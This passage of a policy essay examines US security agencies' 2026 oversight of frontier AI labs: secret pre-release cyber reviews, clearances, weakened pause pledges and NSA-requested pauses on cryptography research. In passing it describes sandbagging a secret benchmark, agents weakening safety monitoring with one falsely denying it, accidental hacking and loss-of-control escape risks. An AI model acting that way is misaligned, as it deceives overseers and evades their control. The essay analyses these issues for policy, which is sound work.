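But that comparison is less exact than critics suggest. Anthropic let the government test Fable before release, and the government punished it for later refusing to withdraw the model. The June order is therefore poor evidence of what happens to a developer that declines the review. It also gives developers a reason to decline, since cooperation did not protect Anthropic. Wilson Sonsini adds that a covered model would be a strong candidate for export controls. A developer that asks the NSA for a ruling might help create the official finding that the government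 later uses to restrict it.

A full review can hold back a new model for 30 days, while Fable was offline for 18. In both cases the developer can go on selling its older models. A developer that cared only about lost days would therefore do better to skip the review and accept a shutdown like Fable's, even if it were certain. Developers presumably worry more that the next order would last longer, or that customers who had already built products on the model would leave.

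Developers also shared models when they had much less to fear. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department's standards agency that gave it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI, the office that now does this testing, reached similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and updated the first two (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Developers can gain from such tests. CAISI's favourable view of Fable's safeguards supported Anthropic's effort to get the export controls lifted. But the earlier agreements did not require anyone to publish results (Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so the public had little way to judge them.

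A true licensing system would also have fewer gaps. The framework does not cover open-weight models or Chinese developers. Companies that officials never briefed may stay out because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Calling the framework "voluntary in name only" is therefore too strong for the industry as a whole, but it is close to right for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell closed models, want government business and have seen officials intervene in a rival's release.

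### The case for secrecy, and against it

Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and point out that the framework is still changing. There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. Suppose it consists of 100 hacking tasks, and a model that solves 60 counts as covered. A developer that knew the tasks and the threshold could train its model to fail enough tasks to score 59, even though a skilled user might later get the model to use the abilities it had been trained to hide. Publishing the tasks could also show foreign governments which attacks the NSA worries about most.

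The first of these arguments is awkward for an administration that calls the review voluntary. A developer that wants to avoid the review can decline to submit its model. It has a reason to cheat on the test only if it wants the credit for taking part without the delay, or if refusing would do it too much harm.

Neither argument justifies hiding how the programme works. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide the rest. Outsiders can't learn, for instance, how officials choose trusted partners or whether they apply the same threshold to every company. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. Officials might give a new model to the Republican Party's national committee before an election but not to the Democrats', or they might hold back one company's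 model while clearing that of a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Because the rules are secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether something like this had happened.

Secrecy may also help the largest developers, since they know the rules and smaller ones don't. Smaller and open-source laboratories told Nolan they feared customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. But a small company exempt from review can release its model without waiting 30 days, which might help it catch up.

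A coalition asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework, while accepting that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a workable division, in which the tests stay classified but developers can tell whether to expect a review from a public measure, such as the computing power used in training. A Semafor columnist offered a simpler explanation for the silence, that officials have not worked out much of a method yet, writing that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". If so, favouritism would be less likely to be planned, but officials would have more room to improvise.

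### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, which Duball describes as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members include Michael of the Pentagon, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. The group reports to Trump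 and Wiles.

The announcement gave the task force a coordinating role and no new legal powers, but its members already have plenty. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies for deceiving consumers, Michael handles the Pentagon's dealings with developers, and Bessent's department helped design the review framework. Coordination could spare developers the contradictory signals that Anthropic received over Mythos. But it also helps officials respond to a dispute over one matter by applying pressure on another, and makes it harder for a developer to find a friendlier agency.

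The task force had adopted a charter and started work by 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its 120-day deadline would fall in mid-February 2027 if the clock started that day. The task force also told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it did not specify the penalty.

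### Clearances as a separate lever

Clayton also has influence through his main job as director of national intelligence, in which he sets the government-wide standards for security clearances. A developer can sell to the public without clearances, but it needs them to do classified work.

A company cannot apply for a facility clearance on its own. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it for particular classified work. For the Pentagon and many other agencies, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company's owners, managers and security procedures. A company under foreign ownership or influence may have to isolate its classified business. At least one senior manager must also hold a personal clearance at the same level as the company's, so a problem with one executive's clearance can put the company's clearance at risk.

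A personnel clearance covers an individual, who needs a sponsor and a job that requires access to classified information. Investigators look at matters such as debts, drug use and foreign contacts.

| | Facility clearance | Personnel clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Time to obtain | 18 months for Anthropic | Often several months, sometimes over a year |
| Who can suspend it | The agency that oversees industrial security | The agency responsible for the person's clearance |
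| Main way to contest a loss | Correct the fault and satisfy the agency | For contractors' staff, a written reply, a hearing and an appeal board |

The hearing is a real protection, but an agency head can bypass it when national security requires. Courts rarely intervene, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the executive branch decides who gets one. Judges can still hear some constitutional claims.

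Trump has already used clearances against a technology company. In April 2025 he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former official who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election, and suspended those of staff at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity firm where Krebs worked. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten employees had clearances and that it expected no material harm, but Krebs resigned within days. Trial judges struck down Trump's orders for similar suspensions at several law firms as unconstitutional, so a developer punished for its speech could argue that its punishment was unconstitutional too.

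A frontier developer that lost its clearances would risk losing its classified contracts, with little effect on its commercial sales. The threat is therefore much weaker than one that would drive away other customers. But officials can revoke clearances with less explanation than a supply-chain risk designation requires, and the damage takes a long time to undo. A company that had to repeat Anthropic's 18 months of vetting would be shut out of classified work for several generations of models. A company might also lose its facility clearance without any dispute, because the government can end the clearance when the company no longer has classified work.

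Pre-release review extends this leverage to developers that don't sell to the military. Levi and colleagues advise them to consider getting clearances for the staff who will deal with the classified benchmark. A developer with no cleared employees might learn that its model is covered but not which tests it passed, which would make it hard to dispute the result or fix the problem. Large defence suppliers already have cleared staff, but a start-up would have to find a sponsor and wait for clearances.

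Foreign staff cannot get an ordinary personnel clearance by waiting, because only US citizens can hold one. Agencies can grant non-citizens with rare expertise limited access to classified information, but not to Top Secret information. These restrictions also apply to permanent residents, although the deemed-export rule treats them like citizens. Naturalised citizens are eligible for clearance, though investigators may look closely at their foreign ties. If the engineer who best understands a model's safeguards is a Canadian with a green card, the company could need her to fix a flaw that its cleared staff are not allowed to describe to her.

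## Whether security ties make developers less willing to slow down

The review under Executive Order 14409 can delay a model's release by 30 days, but the developer can keep training its next model during the review. "Slowing down" can mean delaying a release like this, pausing training or abandoning a line of research. The developer and the agencies lose different things in each case.

| | Example | Cost to the developer | Cost to the agencies |
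|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 | Lost sales, though its own staff can still use the model | Little, if officials already have access |
| Pausing training | OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 | Idle computers and a later next model | The next model arrives late |
| Giving up a line of research | A developer stops teaching models to find software flaws (hypothetical) | An ability that rivals may go on to sell | The ability itself, unless another developer supplies it |

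A pause can be very expensive. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 19 percent every six weeks. If a six-week pause delayed all of that growth by six weeks, each quarter's revenue would be about 16 percent lower than otherwise, which is about $2.6 billion on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. The true loss would be smaller, because existing models would keep selling and attracting new customers. But even a tenth of it, $260 million a quarter, is more than the $150 million a year that Anthropic expected to lose in Pentagon contracts. A developer considering a pause therefore risks losing more to commercial rivals than from displeasing the Pentagon, unless the Pentagon also drives away its other customers.

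### The argument that security ties speed developers up

Agencies want new models quickly. Hegseth's January memorandum called for the Pentagon to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release, and Trump's June directive, NSPM-11, told agencies to buy in ways that bring in new models fast. But both documents are about how quickly agencies adopt finished models. The 30 days start at release, so a developer that delays a release does not break the schedule.

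NSPM-11 is a bigger obstacle to caution because it forbids companies to disable or degrade systems the military depends on. This rule could deter a developer from withdrawing a model that proves dangerous after the military has come to rely on it, though it would not prevent a pause in training.

Rivalry with China could also make delay look disloyal, even if no official calls it that. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*, and AGORA's summary, *2025 AI Action Plan*, lists removing regulations among the plan's measures. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms Trump offered technology executives at the White House in September 2026 as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

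Developers make the China argument too. When Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, it wrote that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He published this in November, after the Pentagon had excluded his company, so he was probably not trying to please a customer, although the argument does suit Anthropic's commercial interests.

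The last premise is that a firm that pauses will lose its place to a less careful one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if the company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave a similar warning in June, when it asked for a way to pause AI development across the industry, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down by itself without regulation, Semafor reports.

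This premise is the most convincing of the three, but it has the least to do with security ties, because a developer that sold only to consumers would have the same worry.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how much safety competing teams would choose. Each team has a skill level and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its progress equals its skill minus its safety level. The team with the most progress wins the race, and its AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level.

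A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If the follower stays behind, it can expect s × (1 − e). It will stay behind as long as that is at least as much, which is true when s is no higher than Δ / e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

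s = Δ / e

or 1, if Δ / e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

Security ties could change both quantities. Officials who describe a Chinese victory as a catastrophe raise enmity (e), while export controls that keep advanced chips from China may widen the lead (Δ). If officials doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1 and the lead from 0.2 to 0.4, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4. This suggests that closer ties to the security agencies need not make developers more reckless, but that alarming talk about China is harmful when nothing widens the lead. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities, so an agency that briefed developers on Chinese progress might make them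 less careful.

The real race may have several winners, and safety doesn't always slow a developer down, since customers will pay for a model that behaves reliably. Many of an American developer's closest rivals are also American, and export controls on China don't widen its lead over those rivals.

### How the pause commitments changed

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a framework describing what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. All three frameworks once included some commitment to stop, and the companies have since made their commitments depend more on what competitors do.

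| | Earlier commitment | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Commits to delay only in certain competitive situations (February 2026) | Unclear evidence of risk, little regulation, and safeguards that one company can't achieve alone |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or deployment on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards aren't ready (2024) | Following the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar rules (February 2025) | Some safeguards do little good unless everyone uses them |
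| OpenAI | Pause development of a model whose risk is "Critical" (2023) | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (April 2025) | Rivals' conduct could change the overall level of risk |

Anthropic's change was the largest. PC Gamer quotes its original policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. The version of 24 February 2026 replaced that commitment with promises that apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do the work of all Anthropic's researchers and engineers or double the pace of AI progress.

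If Anthropic has such a model and is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor near that level has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. But if the race is close and even one rival is careless, Anthropic has not committed to any delay. That is much like the leader's strategy in *Racing to the Precipice*, which is to be careful only as far as the lead allows. (In April Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other cases too, and the current policy says it would "strongly consider" doing so.)

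Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for changing its policy. Its tests could not clearly establish whether models had crossed the danger thresholds. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial left the real danger uncertain. The company also cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said it might be unable to build future safeguards alone. RAND had concluded that protecting model weights from the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national-security community. Under the old policy, Anthropic might eventually have needed the security agencies' help to resume training, which would have given the agencies considerable leverage over the company.

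A rigid pledge to stop training if a model is declared dangerous also gives a company's managers a strong incentive to find that the model falls just below the line. Critics reply that vague promises are easier to break without anyone noticing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable.

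Anthropic published the new policy on the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum. Several outlets connected the two events, including Engadget in *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had told the Wall Street Journal the change had nothing to do with the Pentagon talks, but found it hard not to see a connection.

No public evidence links Anthropic's new policy to government pressure. Hegseth was demanding fewer limits on how the military used Claude, and there is no sign that he cared about the company's rules for training. Anthropic released a safety roadmap and a first risk report along with the policy, which it could hardly have written in a day. A company hoping to appease the Pentagon also would not have publicly refused its terms two days later. The months of earlier talks may still have had some influence, but competition is the simpler explanation. Firstpost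 reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. CP24 (2026) reports that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the change had more to do with safety than with competition. The two explanations overlap, because Kaplan argued that stopping would not help anyone if others carried on.

The same is true of the other two developers. Google DeepMind loosened its framework in the same month that Google dropped its weapons pledge. Both moves may reflect a general change of attitude, but nothing public shows that officials asked for the looser framework. OpenAI made its change two months before it won its first $200 million Pentagon award. Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the new clause, though OpenAI had promised to announce any adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's. In all three cases, government inaction is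 a more plausible cause than government pressure, since a law binding every developer would have removed much of the reason for these exceptions.

### When developers did slow down

The commitments had their first serious test in August 2026, when OpenAI found early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was also dealing with a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack was connected with OpenAI's own research but did not involve Astra.

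OpenAI had promised to pause development at that threshold, and it did so in part. It delayed Astra's wider release (The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026). For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Fortune (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

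OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the cost and delay as "great". The company's new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors, which supports the race model's assumption that safety reduces speed. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework that had required the pause. The revision could make the next pause more useful or easier to avoid.

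By then OpenAI had a classified agreement with the Pentagon that Anthropic had refused to match. If security ties made a developer unable to slow down, OpenAI would not have paused. But two weeks is short, and a hacked company and an embarrassed developer would have had reasons to be careful anyway. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also spoke of preparing for the same abilities to appear elsewhere, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, so he was still thinking about the race.

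Anthropic also slowed down that autumn. In September, Amodei said that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could "greatly reduce the risk" of disaster if researchers used the time well (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). By 14 September, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly agreed on the need to slow down, though Cheng warned that other forces were still pushing for speed (*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

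The developer with the friendlier Pentagon relationship and the one the Pentagon had excluded paused within four months of each other. These two cases suggest that other things, such as alarming test results and what each company expects its rivals to do, matter more than security ties, but they can't show that the ties make no difference.

Officials sometimes wanted developers to go slower than the developers wished. In June, OpenAI complied with officials over GPT-5.6, while Anthropic resisted over Fable until the export-control order. In December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research.

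### Brake or accelerator

Government officials have asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back finished models, or to stop research that might expose secrets. They don't appear to have publicly asked any American developer to pause training a more capable general-purpose model.

Delaying a model's release helps prevent misuse, because criminals and foreign spies can't use an unreleased model. It does much less to prevent loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and can't correct. That danger can arise inside the company, where staff may give an unreleased model access to powerful computers and let it help train its successor. If officials hold back the public version for 30 days while this work continues, the risk of loss of control stays about the same.

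The state partly restrains the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The Action Plan prioritises biosecurity and national-security assessments of models, and the review under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber abilities. These dangers look like the ones security agencies already handle, because they involve an enemy and a target. But the agencies also want some of the same abilities. The NSA was using Mythos in the spring, and the administration wanted a say in which other organisations got it. The state mostly restricts who can use a dangerous model, and does much less to restrict whether a developer builds one.

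Security ties do less to slow developers down over the risk of losing control of AI, and sometimes push them to go faster. Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and a general preparing for war may sincerely believe that. However, the administration's Action Plan also supports research on interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the White House accord six companies signed in September also covers oversight by company boards. Amodei wrote that the accord encouraged steps similar to his own proposal for outside evaluators to work inside developers with employee-level access. He also praised a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These measures might help developers notice a problem, but the accord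 is voluntary and would not make anyone stop.

The two kinds of risk are hard to separate in practice. A model that can break into well-protected computers could also escape from its developer's, so OpenAI responded to a finding about cyberattacks by isolating its training systems, monitoring its models' reasoning and demanding stronger evidence that they behaved as intended. A government concerned only with hacking could prompt similar precautions if it examined models during training. The current review happens close to release, which is probably too late.

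Amodei wants a law that would go further by setting speed limits on AI systems that improve their own successors and controlling the pace of frontier development in general. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on pace by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Such a law would answer the objection that a careful company loses its place to an American rival, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

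Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that is a fatal gap. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international agreement, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. Amodei replies, in effect, that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Much of their disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to control these systems, which nobody knows. Any agreement with China would need someone to check that both sides complied, and intelligence agencies would probably do much of that work.

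## Whether security ties keep safety findings from being published

The NSA's request that developers pause their cryptography research affected what the public could learn as well as how fast the companies worked. A safety finding is evidence that a model can do something dangerous or that its safeguards fail. Outsiders need such findings to judge whether a developer should slow down, and mostly rely on the developer to publish them.

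### How a finding can go unpublished

Classification is the best-known way that security ties can keep safety findings from being published. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, so they normally can't classify a test that a company runs on its own model at its own expense. They may be able to classify the result if an agency commissioned the test, or if the result reveals something about the NSA's classified benchmark. The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. But officials apply that rule to themselves, and outsiders can't easily challenge the secrecy of a document they don't know exists.

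Contract clauses can cover unclassified information too. One common Pentagon clause forbids a contractor to release information about its contract work without written approval, with an exception for fundamental research. Suppose a developer discovers that its model invents details when it summarises reports for an army unit. Under that clause, it would need permission to publish. If its staff found the same fault in the commercial version, they could publish without asking. (Prototype awards like those of July 2025 can have different terms.)

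People with security clearances promise not to reveal classified information, and those with access to the most sensitive kinds must let the government review what they write about their work. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book because he had published it without this review, even though the government did not argue in the case that the book contained secrets.

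A 1951 law also lets the government order inventors to keep patent applications secret. Each order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it, and more than 5,000 have been in force in recent years. These orders matter little for safety findings, because a developer has no reason to patent the discovery that its model deceives people.

Even without a rule against publishing, a manager who expects a report to annoy officials can self-censor by shortening it, delaying it or never commissioning the research. Fear of retaliation has some basis, since Judge Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

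| Route | What it covers | What outsiders can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Information the government owns, controls or commissions | Sometimes that a programme exists, rarely its results |
| Contract clause | Unclassified information about the contract work | The clause, if someone releases the contract |
| Pre-publication review | Writing by people with certain clearances | The approved text, and any complaints from the author |
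| Patent secrecy order | An invention in a patent application | The number of orders in force |
| Self-censorship | Anything | Usually nothing |

### The cryptography findings of 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers were still publishing research on breaking cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July, described two attacks that the company's researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

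Publication let other people check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can verify a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. The AES result was harder to check. It only made an attack faster, so experts had to examine the reasoning.

The companies later made discoveries that did affect cryptography in use, and they told the government first. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. They had been talking privately with the government since the summer.

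The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). A Reuters story carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) added that Google had nearly halted its own cryptography research in November and that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied.

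The NSA has also sent the companies draft rules that might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in algorithms. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding. A clearance requirement could extend pre-publication review to research a company did for its own purposes. A Reuters source said some foreign cryptographers might even be forbidden to see their own work.

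In the first official public notice, on 2 December, the NSA and two other cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It also told them to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

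The announcements did not explain which mathematics was weak or how much easier an attack had become. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) went further than the agency's notice. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but these experts could not examine the discoveries themselves.

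Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had "promptly" reported them. The companies had consulted officials on "what to disclose and when". They said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines, and did not mention a pause.

They did, however, cite Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure and closer work with the security agencies, but objects to slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial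 interest in people trusting the field. The companies' use of her argument suggests they disliked the pause, even if they observed it.

OpenAI's Altman was more accommodating in public, saying that the government should decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research. There is a good argument for his view. Spies can steal an attack only after somebody has worked it out, but the theft can't be undone. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal one.

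But a pause protects the public only if other people can't soon make the same discovery. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also applies to cryptography, and Chinese researchers kept working, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead. Meanwhile, defenders would know less about which systems to replace first.

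### The voluntary review of the 1980s

The NSA has tried to manage cryptography research before. In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society of engineers that presenting cryptography papers to foreigners might break arms-export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. The next year, the government imposed a patent secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and withdrew the order within months after protests.

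The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not insist on them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the restraints were unnecessary.

Some researchers submitted papers, others ignored the scheme, and the NSA seldom asked for changes. The scheme's weakness became obvious in 1989, when the agency objected to a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, who worked at Xerox. A copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it online. The agency then dropped its objection. Open research in cryptography flourished in those years and produced much of what now protects online shopping and banking. Inman had feared that it would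 also help foreign governments. It may have, but any evidence would probably still be secret.

The NSA's current request is likely to be more effective than its 1981 request to cryptographers. A cryptographer then needed little more than a pencil and a modest computer, and hundreds of people at independent universities could refuse. The strongest AI-assisted work now depends on unreleased models at a few companies, all of which need the government's goodwill for other reasons. Anthropic reportedly paused while it was fighting the Pentagon in court, so its cooperation does not seem to have required friendly relations with the government.

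The two requests also differ in scope and openness. The 1981 scheme applied to finished papers, and academics had debated its terms publicly. The NSA has now asked companies not to do some of the research, so if a company complies, there may never be a finding to publish. Outsiders know the NSA's proposed rules only through leaks.

### What the public learns about government models

When frontier developers release a major commercial model, they publish a report, often called a system card, on the model's dangerous abilities and how well its safeguards worked in tests. No comparable public report on Claude Gov appears to exist, although Anthropic said it gave the model the same safety testing as its other models.

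Reports on the commercial models are a poor substitute because Claude Gov is trained differently. Readers can infer little about it from a result showing that ordinary Claude turns down 99 percent of some kind of request. Much of what outsiders know about Claude Gov's safeguards came out only because Anthropic sued.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish reports on new or substantially modified frontier models. It is unclear whether a government version such as Claude Gov counts as substantially modified. The law lets a developer remove material to protect national security, but the developer must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The public would learn more from a report on Claude Gov with marked gaps than from no report.

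Government test results are also hard to find. In late 2024, American and British testers published joint reports on a Claude model and on OpenAI's o1. CAISI later published a detailed and unflattering evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. American developers' agreements with CAISI don't require publication. A developer can therefore quote CAISI's favourable findings, as Anthropic did with Fable's new safeguards, while unfavourable findings may never be published.

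The strongest direct evidence of missing findings comes from VandeHei, who reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". The article doesn't name the models, explain what was wrong with them or identify its sources. If the report is right, officials acted on at least some of what they found, but outsiders can't tell whether they objected to the models because of hacking, some other danger or politics.

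### What developers still publish

Defence contracts have not stopped developers from publishing embarrassing results about their commercial models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, around the time both companies won Pentagon awards, and released the results. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models were more vulnerable to simulated abuse than Anthropic's.

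OpenAI disclosed more serious safety problems after it signed its classified agreement in February 2026. In July its models accidentally hacked Hugging Face, and in August OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed Astra's "critical" cybersecurity rating before releasing the model broadly. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune.

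Some of these disclosures are weaker evidence of openness than others. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked, so OpenAI could not have kept that incident quiet for long. Announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its capabilities. On 20 October, OpenAI described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. This disclosure is stronger evidence of openness because an outsider would have had little chance of discovering the behavior, and revealing it did not make OpenAI's products look good.

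A developer with a classified contract can still publish damaging findings, at least about its ordinary products. Much less has been published about military use. No published incident is known to come from a classified network, which could mean that nothing serious has gone wrong there or that nobody is allowed to describe what has.

### The evidence from drug trials

Medicine offers a way to estimate how much selective publication can hide from readers. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials in the US drug regulator's files with the versions in medical journals. The regulator had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals left 22 unpublished, published 11 in a form that suggested success, and published 3 with their disappointing results. A doctor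 who read the journals would have seen 48 favourable trials out of 51, or 94 percent, although the regulator had judged only 51 percent of all the trials positive.

Industry funding is also associated with more favourable results across drug and device research. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined many studies of this research and found that manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27 percent more often than others, and reached favourable conclusions about 34 percent more often. Part of that difference could be because companies choose to test products that are likely to work.

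These numbers do not apply directly to defence money. A drug maker wants its own product to look good, and so does an AI developer, whether or not it sells to the Pentagon. But the Pentagon is a customer that wants to know about faults before it relies on a model, so its money could lead to both more testing and less publication.

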